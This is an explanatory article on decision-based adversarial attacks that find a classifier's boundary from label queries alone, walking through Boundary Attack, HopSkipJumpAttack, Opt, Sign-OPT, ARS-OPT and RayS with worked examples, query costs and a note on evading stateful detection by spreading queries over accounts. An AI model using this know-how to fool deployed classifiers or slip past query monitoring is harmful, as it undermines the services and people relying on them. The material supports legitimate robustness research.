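# Finding a classifier's decision boundary from few label queries, and why this does not directly yield universal perturbations

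## What are a decision boundary, a label query and a universal perturbation?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "tiger cat" or "bus". Neural networks do this well, but small, deliberate changes to the pixels can make them return a different label while a person still sees the same picture. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a tiger cat, but labels it a bus after the pixel values are changed slightly.

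Such a change is usually called an adversarial perturbation. One family of search methods finds these perturbations by submitting images to a classifier and looking only at the labels it returns. These methods work on one image at a time, and the perturbation they find is fitted to that image. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that changes the label of most images. Both kinds of perturbation move images across the boundary between classes, but a method that finds the first kind with few label queries does not necessarily find the second kind with few queries.

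### The classifier and its boundary

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale images in ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. An image made up of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a classifier is a function C that assigns one label to each point in that space.

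Inside, the network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, condense these scores into a single number. Take an original image x with label c, and let x′ be a changed version of it. The margin function S is

S(x′) = (highest score of any class other than c at x′) − (score of c at x′).

When S is positive, another class scores higher than c and the classifier misclassifies x′. Here, "misclassifies" means only that the classifier gives x′ a different label from the one it gave x. If the original label was wrong, the new one may be correct. When S is negative, the label is still c. The decision boundary is the set of points where S = 0, so that c ties with the highest-scoring other class.

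Two dimensions are enough to see the geometry. Suppose an "image" has only two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and the classifier computes f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, returning label A when f is negative and B when it is positive. The boundary is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. The point (1, 1) has f = −3, so its label is A, and for this point f can serve as S. What is the smallest change that takes it to the line? Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the answer for any linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b:

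r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

Here w = (3, 4) and ‖w‖² = 25, so r = (0.36, 0.48), a step of length 0.6. This step ends exactly on the line, so DeepFool lengthens the final step by 2% to cross it. The step points along w, which is perpendicular to the line and is called the boundary's normal vector. The path to the line is longer in every other direction. For example, the point would travel a distance of 1 if it moved only to the right, or 0.75 if it moved only upwards. The distance to the boundary along a chosen direction is called a ray distance.

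The boundary of a real image classifier is a curved surface in thousands of dimensions, and its distance and direction vary from image to image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that the smallest perturbation that takes an image to the boundary still meets it at a right angle, as in the toy example.

### What a query returns

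Anyone who knows the numbers 3, 4 and −10 can calculate the shortest step. Now suppose the classifier sits behind a web service, and a searcher can only submit points and read their labels. The service labels (1.5, 1) as A and (2.5, 1) as B. The searcher never sees the values of f at these points, which are −1.5 and +1.5. From the two labels, the searcher can tell that the boundary passes somewhere between the points, but not how near it is to either or which way it runs.

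A label query gives the classifier one input and returns one label, which reveals only the sign of S at that input. All methods that use labels alone, including the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues and the HopSkipJumpAttack of Chen and colleagues, must estimate distances and directions from these signs.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on classifiers by what the attacker can observe. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters, and so can compute the gradient, the direction in which S rises fastest. In the score-based setting, the attacker can only send queries, but each answer includes the confidence scores. The attacker therefore knows the value of S and can make small changes to the image to find which way it rises. The label-only setting, which NIST calls "decision-based" and many papers call "hard-label",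 is the most restrictive. Brendel and colleagues argued for studying it because deployed systems rarely reveal their scores but must reveal their decisions to be useful. An attacker without inside access can also compute a perturbation on a surrogate model, a network the attacker fully controls, and hope that it works on the target too.

Settings also differ in their aim. An untargeted search succeeds when the label changes to anything else. A targeted search must produce one particular label t, so S becomes the score of t minus the highest score of any other class, and the relevant boundary is the edge of the region where the classifier assigns the label t. This boundary is much harder to reach. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 correctly classified images from each of several datasets, picked a random target class for each image, and followed a straight line whose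 direction they derived from a picture outside the target class. The line entered the target region in 21.5% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Deriving the direction from a picture of the target class raised these figures to 38.7% and 10.1%. The standard definitions of per-image and universal perturbations are both untargeted.

### How large is a perturbation?

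A perturbation is small if its norm is small, and the two most common norms are l2 and l-infinity. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The two norms of the same perturbation can differ greatly. Changing one pixel value by 10 gives a norm of 10 in both cases. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by 10 still gives an l-infinity norm of 10, but the l2 norm is 10 × √150,528, or about 3,880.

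Papers also differ in their units. Image files store pixel values from 0 to 255, but many experiments rescale them to run from 0 to 1, which divides both norms by 255. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) allowed an l-infinity norm of 10 or an l2 norm of 2,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, equivalent to about 0.039 and 7.8 on the 0 to 1 scale. The average ImageNet validation image has an l-infinity norm of about 250 and an l2 norm of about 50,000, so each limit is about 4% of the corresponding average. Spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, an l2 norm of 2,000 changes each value by about 5 on the 0 to 255 scale, which most people would not notice.

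### Two goals

With a norm in hand, both goals fit on a line each.

- **Per-image goal:** given an image x, find the r of smallest norm such that C(x + r) ≠ C(x).
- **Universal goal:** find one v, with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, such that C(x + v) ≠ C(x) with probability at least 1 − δ over images x from a distribution μ.

The distribution μ describes the images the classifier is used on, such as natural photographs. The number ξ limits the size of the pattern, and δ is the largest allowed share of images whose label stays the same. With an l-infinity limit of ξ = 10 and δ = 0.2, the pattern can change each pixel value by at most 10 steps and must change the label of at least 80% of images.

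In the per-image problem, the searcher looks for the smallest r that succeeds on a given image x. In the universal problem, the size of v is fixed and the goal is for it to succeed as often as possible. The most important difference is that the searcher chooses r after seeing x, so r can depend on everything about x and the stretch of boundary nearest to it, but has to choose v before knowing which image it will be applied to.

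In the toy classifier, the step (0.36, 0.48) takes the point (1, 1) to the line. Adding the same step to (2, 2), which has label B and f = 4, raises f to 7 and moves the point further from the boundary. The shortest step from (2, 2) to the line is (−0.48, −0.64), which is in the opposite direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that in any linear classifier with two equally common classes, a single vector can fool only half of the points. Linear classifiers are an easy case, since the boundary has the same normal vector everywhere.

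Checking a universal perturbation also takes more queries than checking a perturbation for one image. One query settles whether r works on x. Whether v works depends on a probability over all images, which nobody can compute. *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations* (2018), an early attempt to find universal perturbations from labels alone, can only estimate this probability from a sample of images. The share of sampled images whose label changes is the fooling rate. If the true rate is 80%, a sample of 100 images estimates it with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 images with a standard error of about 1.3. Scoring one candidate v with any precision therefore takes hundreds of queries.

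Fooling rates from different papers are not always directly comparable, because papers compute them over different sets of images. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) counts label changes among all images in the dataset. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did the same in 2016 with the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, including those the network misclassified before any perturbation. Yuan and colleagues, like many who work on single images, start with only correctly classified images.

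### Why the number of queries matters

NIST calls reducing the number of queries the primary challenge for attackers without access to the model's internals, and reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries for one evasion. Query budgets have fallen since 2019, when Chen and colleagues allowed up to 25,000 queries per image. Yuan and colleagues now compare methods at budgets from 500 to 5,000.

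Part of the reason is money. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists 1,000 free label detections a month, then $1.50 per thousand up to five million and $1.00 per thousand beyond that. The default quota is 1,800 label detections per minute. A search of 25,000 queries therefore costs $36 and takes 14 minutes, but running it on 1,000 images would need 25 million queries, which would cost about $27,500 if they were all made in one month and take nearly ten days. With 500 queries per image, the same test would cost about $750 and take under five hours. Prices are similar for large models that accept both images and text. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) estimates that 121 queries cost $0.154 on GPT-5, $0.207 on Gemini-3.5-Flash and $0.213 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, or between 0.13 and 0.18 cents per query.

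Anyone testing how robust a public service is must pay for the same queries as an attacker. Chen and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for wanting an efficient method.

Long searches are also easier to detect. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) estimate in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that a label-only search often sends up to tens of thousands of nearly identical images. A provider that compares incoming queries with earlier ones can spot the pattern and ban the account. Their detector reached a true positive rate of 1.00 against several well-known searches, with false alarms in at most 6% of cases. Such monitoring makes each extra query a risk as well as an expense, but it is not a complete defence, because innocent users also send similar images, such as successive frames from a security camera, and an attacker can spread queries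 over several accounts.

Under these conditions, a universal perturbation is attractive because, once found, it can be applied to a new image with one addition and no queries. A few thousand labels can be enough to find a short way across the boundary for one image, but the result seldom works on the next. *Decision-BADGE* (Yu, Jeon and Hwang, 2023) describes methods that find the boundary with few queries as "not appropriate for crafting UAPs", or universal adversarial perturbations, because what they produce is specific to an image. This leaves two questions: why the result so seldom transfers, and which parts of the search are still useful, and with how many queries, when one perturbation has to work on most images.

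## How can labels alone locate the boundary near one image?

A searcher who has the image x and any point with a different label can find the boundary by binary search, because the label changes somewhere on the straight line between the two points. The searcher queries the midpoint. If the midpoint has the same label as x, the search continues in the half farther from x, and otherwise in the nearer half. Each query halves the remaining segment, whose ends always have different labels.

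When the aim is a small l2 norm, HopSkipJumpAttack, the method of Chen and colleagues, stops searching once the remaining stretch is at most d^(−3/2) of the original line, where d is the number of pixel values in the image. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, that is one part in about 170,000. Each query halves the stretch, so the search needs 18 queries (2¹⁷ is 131,072 and 2¹⁸ is 262,144). On ImageNet, where d = 150,528, the tolerance is one part in about 58 million and the search needs 26 queries, only eight more for an image with 49 times as many pixel values.

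Finding a misclassified starting point also usually takes few queries. Brendel and colleagues fill an image with random pixel values and try again if the classifier gives it the same label as x. Chen and colleagues blend x with random noise and increase the share of noise until the label changes. A targeted search can start from any image with the target label.

Binary search measures the distance to the boundary along only one line. According to Brendel and colleagues, searching along a random direction gives large, very visible perturbations, orders of magnitude larger than those of typical attacks that use gradients, scores or surrogate models. The line may also cross the boundary several times, in which case the search may not find the nearest crossing.

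Noisy labels can also make binary search fail, because after one wrong label it can spend all its remaining queries in the half that does not contain the boundary. If a classifier returns a wrong label 5% of the time, a search of 26 queries has about a 74% chance of getting at least one wrong label. When Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) randomly changed 5% of the labels from a classifier for handwritten digits, the median perturbation from HopSkipJumpAttack almost quadrupled in size. Their method, *PopSkipJump*, replaces binary search with a procedure that keeps a probability distribution over the boundary's position and the noise level, and picks each query to be as informative as possible. Even with 10% of labels changed, its perturbations were as small as without noise, and it used roughly a third more queries than HopSkipJumpAttack did at that noise level.

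### Boundary Attack

With a point on the boundary in hand, the task is to slide along the boundary to somewhere closer to x. Boundary Attack does this by trial and error:

1. Start from a misclassified image, such as random noise.
2. Take a small step in a random direction, then correct the endpoint so that it is exactly as far from x as before. This sideways step moves around x on a sphere. Query the result.
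3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step straight towards x and query again.
4. Keep the new point if the classifier still mislabels it. Otherwise discard it and go back to the last good point.
5. Adjust both step sizes to their recent success rates, and repeat from step 2.

The sideways step brings the point no closer to x, but it can reach a place from which the point can move forward. The method adjusts the length of the sideways step according to its success rate. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of the step, about half of all random directions should end on each side of it. The method therefore shortens the step when far fewer than half succeed and lengthens it when half or more do. The forward step shrinks and grows with its own success rate, and the search has converged once this step has shrunk to almost nothing. The input need not be an image. *DTP-Attack*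 (2026) uses the same sideways and forward steps, with adaptive sizes, against programs that predict trajectories.

Given enough queries, Boundary Attack finds changes about as small as those found by strong white-box attacks, which use gradients. Brendel and colleagues ran it on 250 ImageNet images against ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and the median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. The median was 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini and Wagner attack, both white-box methods. Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge, measured over 20 images. At Google's prices, that many queries would cost about $1,800 for one image, and they would take about 11 hours. Far fewer queries are enough if the searcher only wants a change too small to notice.

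Boundary Attack needs so many queries because it makes little use of what earlier ones revealed. Close to a flat stretch of boundary, the label at the end of a step depends only on whether the step has a positive or negative component along the normal vector. If a step in one direction fails, a step in the opposite direction would probably have succeeded. After a failure, Boundary Attack adjusts its step size but draws a new random direction without using this information about the boundary's orientation. After a success, it moves to the new point and does not store the direction that led there. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism, that the method relies almost entirely on random sampling and neglects information from past queries.

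### HopSkipJumpAttack

Chen and colleagues also send out random probes, but they use every label to estimate the normal vector. Let x_t be the current point on the boundary, and let φ be +1 at any point the classifier mislabels and −1 at any point that still has the label of x. The estimate is

g = (1/B) Σ φ(x_t + δu_b) u_b,

where u₁ to u_B are random directions of length 1. Here δ is the length of a probe, and has nothing to do with the δ in the definition of a universal perturbation.

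The average includes probes that end on the misclassified side unchanged and probes that end on the original side reversed. If the boundary is flat, every term therefore points at least partly toward the misclassified side. The components parallel to the boundary are random and tend to cancel, while the components along the normal share a sign and add up. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019), which appeared shortly before HopSkipJumpAttack, assigns signs to its probes in the same way.

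One round of the method goes as follows.

- **Boundary search.** A binary search between x and the latest misclassified point gives x_t, just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
- **Normal estimate.** The searcher sends B = 100√t probes in round t, so 100 in the first round and 200 in the fourth, and computes g.
- **Step-size search.** The searcher tries a step from x_t in the direction of g, with length ‖x_t − x‖/√t, and halves it until the endpoint has a wrong label.
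- **Return to the boundary.** A binary search from that endpoint towards x gives the next boundary point. This is also the boundary search of the next round.

The version for small l-infinity norms keeps only the sign of each entry of g and, when moving back toward the original image, limits the change to each pixel value separately. Its binary search uses a tolerance of d^(−2), which raises the number of queries per search to 24 on CIFAR-10 and 35 on ImageNet.

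Chen and colleagues add one refinement to the estimate. Because x_t sits slightly inside the misclassified region, more than half of the probes return +1. Suppose 90 out of 100 do. The plain average then consists mostly of random vectors with the same sign, which is mostly noise. Subtracting the mean label φ̄, which they call a baseline, gives

g = (1/(B − 1)) Σ (φ(x_t + δu_b) − φ̄) u_b.

With φ̄ = 0.8, each of the 90 common labels has a weight of 0.2 and each of the ten rare ones has a weight of −1.8. The extra weight is appropriate because the rare labels mark the directions in which the boundary is close. Chen and colleagues prove that the baseline reduces the variance of the estimate once the mean label's distance from zero exceeds a threshold of order 1/√B. For 100 probes, this threshold is about 0.1, which corresponds to a 55 to 45 split of the labels.

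On ImageNet, counting both the batches of probes and the binary searches, 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds, 5,000 for about 16 and 20,000 for about 42. The normal estimates take 86% of the queries in the shortest of these runs and 94% in the longest. They are quick because the probes in a batch do not depend on each other, so the searcher can send them all at once, whereas Boundary Attack has to wait for each label before choosing its next step.

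### One round by hand

Under the toy classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 from the previous section, the image x = (1, 1) has label A and lies 0.6 from the boundary. The searcher knows that (2.5, 1) has label B.

Binary search between the two points queries (1.75, 1), which is A, then (2.125, 1), which is B, then (1.9375, 1), which is A, and so on. After ten queries the ends of the search interval are less than 0.0015 apart, close enough to write the boundary point as (2, 1). Its distance from x is 1.

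Now the searcher sends four probes of length 0.1 from (2, 1).

| Direction u | Point queried | Label | φ | φu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2.1, 1) | B | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (2.08, 1.06) | B | +1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0, −1) | (2, 0.9) | A | −1 | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (2.06, 0.92) | A | −1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The average of the last column is (0.3, 0.6), or (0.447, 0.894) when rescaled to length 1. The true normal is (0.6, 0.8), so the estimate is about 10 degrees off. The two probes with label B alone would have given an error of 35 degrees, so including the "failures" reduces the error by about 25 degrees. The labels split evenly, so the mean label is zero and the baseline leaves the direction unchanged.

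In round 1 the step has length 1/√1 = 1 and ends at (2.447, 1.894). The classifier labels this point B, so the step doesn't need to be halved. (Halving matters on curved boundaries, where a long step can run back into the region of the original label.) The new point is 1.70 from x, further than before. But the line from x to this point is much closer to the normal direction than the old horizontal line was, and the binary search back along it finds the boundary at about (1.548, 1.339). This boundary point is 0.64 from x, down from 1. A second round with the same imperfect estimate would reduce the distance to 0.61.

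### Why the probes are so short

An estimate made from random probes has two kinds of error. One is scatter, which shrinks as the searcher sends more probes. The other is bias, which stays however many probes there are, and which comes from the curvature of the boundary. Chen and colleagues bound the bias for a point x_t exactly on the boundary:

cos ∠(E[g], ∇S(x_t)) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S(x_t)‖²).

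Here E[g] is the estimate averaged over all possible draws of the probes, and ∇S(x_t) is the true gradient of the margin function, which points along the normal. The constant L limits how quickly the gradient can change from place to place, and is zero for a linear function such as f. A cosine of 1 means the average estimate has exactly the right direction, and the bound approaches 1 as δ goes to zero.

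The proof starts from a sphere of possible probe directions, with the normal as its north pole. S is certain to rise near the north pole, where the label is certain to be wrong, and to fall near the south pole. In a band around the equator, the slope of S is so slight that the curvature can outweigh it, so the label may indicate the wrong sign for the slope. The band's width is proportional to δ.

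In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere lies close to its equator, so the component of a random direction along the normal is typically about 1/√d, or 0.0026 for an ImageNet image. As d grows, the share of probes that fall in the band therefore grows like √d, while the useful part of an average probe shrinks like 1/√d. The error relative to the signal then grows like δd, so δ must shrink like 1/d to keep it steady. For the bound to guarantee a cosine of 0.9 on ImageNet, δ can be at most about two millionths of ‖∇S‖/L.

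The probes can't be made arbitrarily short, because binary search never puts x_t exactly on the boundary. It leaves a gap of up to d^(−3/2) times the length of the line it searched. A probe of length δ typically moves only δ/√d towards or away from the boundary. If that is much less than the gap, every probe returns the same label and the searcher learns nothing. Chen and colleagues set δ to 1/d of the length of the line, so the typical movement is d^(−3/2) of that length, the same size as the largest gap. This is why the binary search uses a tolerance of d^(−3/2).

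They tested this choice on CIFAR-10 by comparing the estimates with the network's true gradients. They tried five probe lengths, from a hundredth to a hundred times the proposed length, and the proposed length gave the highest average cosine similarity. The bound covers only the average over all draws. How far a single batch strays from that average depends on the dimension, as a later section works out.

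Very short probes can also fail in practice. *Perceptual Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2019) points out that rounding or compression easily removes subtle changes to an image. For a line of length 10 on ImageNet, with pixel values on the 0 to 1 scale, δ is 0.000066. Spread over all the pixel values, that is about 0.00004 of one step per value on the 0 to 255 scale. A service that accepts only whole-number pixel values would round nearly all of it away, so a searcher would need longer probes and would have to accept more bias.

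### What the search converges to

Chen and colleagues also prove that their rounds converge, but the proof uses the true gradient, which a label-only search can only estimate. It also assumes two classes and a smooth S whose gradient never comes close to zero on the boundary. If the step in round t has length ‖x_t − x‖t^(−q), with q strictly between 1/2 and 1, then the angle between the normal and the line from x to x_t shrinks to zero, and one minus its cosine is at most a constant times t^(q−1). In practice they use q = 1/2, which is just outside the theorem's range but did best of the schemes they compared on CIFAR-10.

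The search converges to a stationary point, where the line from x meets the boundary at a right angle. Moving slightly along the boundary in any direction from there leaves the distance to x unchanged to first order. The closest point on the boundary has this property, but other points can too. Suppose x lies in a corridor with one wall at distance 1 and the other at distance 3. Both walls have a stationary point, so a search that starts behind the far wall can settle at distance 3.

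Repeated searches from the same image can end at different points on the boundary. Brendel and colleagues ran Boundary Attack ten times on one image and found two basic end results, at similar distances. In *BOSH*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) ran Sign-OPT, another label-only search, from about 400 random starting points for one handwritten digit. The final l2 distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55, while those of the white-box Carlini and Wagner attack mostly fell between 1.41 and 1.47. On a classifier built from decision trees, the Sign-OPT distances ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Xiao and colleagues therefore run a pool of searches in parallel, repeatedly drop the worst and use the earlier results to draw new candidates. This took about a tenth of the queries that plain restarts would need.

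The difference matters more when measuring robustness than when attacking, since an attacker can use any small enough perturbation. The distance that a label-only search finds is an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, and a large value may only mean that the search got stuck.

### Results in 2019, and since

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJumpAttack with Boundary Attack and with Opt, a method that measures distances along rays. For ImageNet they took 100 correctly classified images, spread evenly over ten randomly chosen classes, and attacked a pretrained ResNet-50. All three methods started from the same kind of noisy blend. The table gives the median l2 distance for untargeted attacks, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

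| Method | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 36.86 changes each pixel value by about 24 steps out of 255. A distance of 9.75 changes it by about 6 steps, and 0.84 by about half a step. HopSkipJumpAttack got closer with 5,000 queries than Boundary Attack did with 20,000. The test was small, with one hundred images and one network, but the gaps are large, and the methods ranked in the same order on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The median distances there, at 1,000 queries, were 2.78 for Boundary Attack, 2.07 for Opt and 0.56 for HopSkipJumpAttack.

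Targeted searches were much harder. On the same ImageNet images, HopSkipJumpAttack's median perturbation was 71.99 after 1,000 queries, 38.79 after 5,000 and 10.95 after 20,000. The median after 20,000 queries for a chosen label was still larger than the median after 1,000 queries for any wrong label. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the starting point, an arbitrary picture from the target class, from which the search may fall into a bad local minimum.

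The theorems assume a smooth margin function, but HopSkipJumpAttack works without one. Chen and colleagues turned every pixel of the handwritten digits black or white and classified the result with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that has no useful gradient. With the cut between black and white at half brightness, HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median l2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. Because it doesn't need a gradient, people still use HopSkipJumpAttack to test robustness. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran it on tree-based detectors of phishing links and network intrusions. Because it needs so many queries, they used only 120 examples, compared with 300 for other black-box attacks.

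The 2019 figures are out of date as a measure of how few queries a search needs. Xu and colleagues ran HopSkipJumpAttack and its successors on 1,000 ImageNet images against another network, Inception-v4. They reported mean l2 distances, which are not comparable with the medians above. HopSkipJumpAttack averaged 44.53 at 2,000 queries and 11.65 at 10,000. QEBA, which makes the same kind of estimate but draws its probes from a smaller space of patterns, averaged 16.54 and 3.66 at the same query counts. The best method, which also took directions from two surrogate models, averaged 9.91 and 3.05.

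In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) still estimate the normal with the signed average of random probes, which an earlier method made popular. They draw the probes in the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into far fewer numbers and rebuilds them, so the estimate has far fewer dimensions to cover.

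## Can measuring distances along rays save queries?

HopSkipJumpAttack estimates the boundary's normal vector at a boundary point and steps along it. Another family of searches picks a direction from the image x, measures the distance to the boundary in that direction, and then turns the direction to shorten the distance. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) introduced this idea with a method called Opt. Each distance takes many queries to measure, and most later reductions in queries came from measuring fewer distances.

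### From labels to distances

For a direction θ, the ray distance is

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 such that C(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ C(x).

For a targeted search, the condition becomes C(x + λθ/‖θ‖) = t. If the ray never reaches a suitable label, the distance is infinite.

Turning a ray slightly usually changes the distance along it to the boundary slightly, whereas a label stays the same until the point crosses the boundary. A searcher can therefore use yes-or-no answers to measure this distance and reduce it step by step. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance D, the distance along a ray at an angle φ to the normal is D/cos φ.

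Opt measures the distance to the boundary along a new direction by stepping outwards at fixed intervals until the label changes, then running a binary search within the last interval. Later directions differ only slightly from earlier ones, so for these it starts at the previous distance, moves in or out by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two points, and then runs a binary search between them.

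To find out how to turn the ray, Opt measures a second distance in a slightly different direction:

ĝ = [(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β] u.

Here u is a random vector and β is 0.005. Opt averages 20 such estimates and moves θ in the direction opposite to their average, with a step size found by trial. If measuring a distance takes ten queries, each average takes about 200 queries, not counting the search for a step size.

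Cheng and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to get close to a stationary point grows at most in proportion to d, the number of pixel values. The proof assumes that g is smooth and that the distances are accurate enough. On 100 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 as the classifier, Opt reached a mean l2 distance of 4.71 after an average of 127,086 queries, while Boundary Attack reached 5.98 after 123,407. In the 2019 HopSkipJumpAttack comparison, however, Boundary Attack had the smaller median distance after 20,000 queries.

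### When a ray crosses more than once

g is defined as the distance to the first crossing, but a binary search may find a later one. Suppose that along one ray the original label holds up to distance 2, a different label from 2 to 3, the original again from 3 to 6.5, and a different label beyond that. The true ray distance is 2. A binary search between 0 and 8 queries the points at 4 and 6, gets the original label both times, discards everything nearer, and ends at 6.5.

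Opt's outward steps partly solve this problem. Steps of 0.8 hit the near strip at 2.4, but steps of 1.9 land at 1.9 and 3.8 and miss it. Shorter steps catch narrower strips but use more queries. After the first measurement, Opt looks only near the previous distance, so it can keep following a far crossing.

Bulges in the boundary also make g jump. A ray that just grazes a bulge reaches the boundary after a short distance, but a slight turn can make it miss the bulge and travel much further. Cheng and colleagues therefore call g "usually continuous".

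### Sign-OPT needs one query per direction

A searcher who knows g(θ) can find out whether a nearby direction is shorter without measuring it. Sign-OPT, a 2020 successor to Opt, queries the nearby direction at the distance already known for θ. In the form that Xu and colleagues give, sign(g(θ + εu) − g(θ)) is −1 if the point

x + g(θ) (θ + εu)/‖θ + εu‖

has a wrong label, and +1 otherwise. The search then adds up the signs over Q random directions and updates θ:

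v = (1/Q) Σ sign(g(θ + εu_i) − g(θ)) u_i,  θ ← θ − ηv,

where η is the step size. This is much like HopSkipJumpAttack's signed average of probes, except that all the probes here are equally far from x.

In the toy classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, the ray from x = (1, 1) in direction θ = (1, 0) meets the boundary at distance 1. Testing u = (0, 1) with ε = 0.1 puts the query point at about (1.995, 1.100), where f is 0.38 and the label is B. The boundary is therefore closer along the new direction, so the sign is −1 and the update turns θ upwards, towards the normal. Opt would have used several more queries to find that the new distance is 0.887.

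A wrong label shows that the boundary is no farther away along the new direction than along the old one. This can also be true when the label is unchanged, because the ray may already have crossed the boundary and returned to the original class's region.

The signs discard how steep each slope is, but the estimate loses surprisingly little accuracy. Xu and colleagues show that, for q random directions at right angles to one another, the squared cosine between the sign-based estimate and the true gradient averages (1 + (2/π)(q − 1))/d. Exact slopes would give q/d. With 200 directions, the values are about 128/d and 200/d. But a sign takes one query and an exact slope takes about ten, so 200 queries would yield only about 20 exact slopes, which would give 20/d.

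### Accelerating the search

ARS-OPT, which Xu and colleagues published in December 2025, keeps the sign-based estimate and changes how the search uses it. It borrows from Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which evaluates the slope at a point further along the current path. Each round has three steps:

1. Blend the current direction θ with a second vector m, which accumulates earlier updates, to get a lookahead direction θ̃ = (1 − α)θ + αm.
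2. Estimate v from signs at θ̃, then measure the slope of g along v. The slope times v is the gradient estimate g₁.
3. Set the new θ to θ̃ − g₁/L̂, where L̂ is a constant that limits the step. Update m with a rescaled estimate g₂, whose average equals the true gradient.

Xu and colleagues prove that for an idealised version of ARS-OPT, the gap to the best distance shrinks like 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex. A ray distance depends only on the direction of θ, not its length, so it cannot satisfy this assumption unless it is constant. The evidence for ARS-OPT therefore comes from experiments.

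The results for untargeted attacks are mixed. On 1,000 ImageNet images, ARS-OPT's mean l2 distance after 10,000 queries was 7.21 on a Swin Transformer, compared with 9.90 for Sign-OPT. On Inception-v4, ARS-OPT's was 9.30 and Sign-OPT's was 8.79, and Sign-OPT was ahead from 4,000 queries onward. Restricting the random directions to a smaller space of 56 by 56 pixels reduced ARS-OPT's distance on Inception-v4 to 3.92, a far larger gain than acceleration gave there. Acceleration helped more in targeted attacks. On the Swin Transformer, ARS-OPT's mean distance after 20,000 queries was 6.96, compared with 19.95 for Sign-OPT.

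Xu and colleagues report distances at fixed query budgets, not the number of queries until success. They also give success rates against CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When the perturbation's l2 norm was limited to √(0.001d), about 12.3 for a 224 by 224 image, ARS-OPT succeeded on 30.7% of images within 10,000 queries and Sign-OPT on 19.4%.

### RayS flips blocks of signs

When the l-infinity norm of the change is limited, the search can work without gradients. Strong white-box attacks under this norm often change every pixel value by the maximum amount, up or down. RayS, introduced by Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu in 2020, therefore considers only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. A point on the ray from the input x in direction d is x + rd, where r is the l-infinity norm of the change.

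RayS starts with a direction whose entries are all +1. It flips the signs in one block of entries, measures the distance along the new ray, and keeps the flip if the distance is shorter. After trying every block, it halves the block size and repeats. Large blocks can work because neighbouring pixels often need to change in the same direction.

Take an image with four grey pixels, all at 0.5, and let the margin function for a change δ be

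S = 2δ₁ + δ₂ − 6δ₃ + 4δ₄ − 0.3.

The ray distance along a sign direction d is 0.3 divided by 2d₁ + d₂ − 6d₃ + 4d₄. If this sum is zero or negative, the ray never crosses the boundary. RayS starts with blocks of two pixels and proceeds as follows.

| Pixels flipped | Direction tried | Sum | Ray distance | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (+1, +1, +1, +1) | 1 | 0.300 | Start |
| 1 and 2 | (−1, −1, +1, +1) | −5 | None | No |
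| 3 and 4 | (+1, +1, −1, −1) | 5 | 0.060 | Yes |
| 1 | (−1, +1, −1, −1) | 1 | 0.300 | No |
| 2 | (+1, −1, −1, −1) | 3 | 0.100 | No |
| 3 | (+1, +1, +1, −1) | −7 | None | No |
| 4 | (+1, +1, −1, +1) | 13 | 0.023 | Yes |

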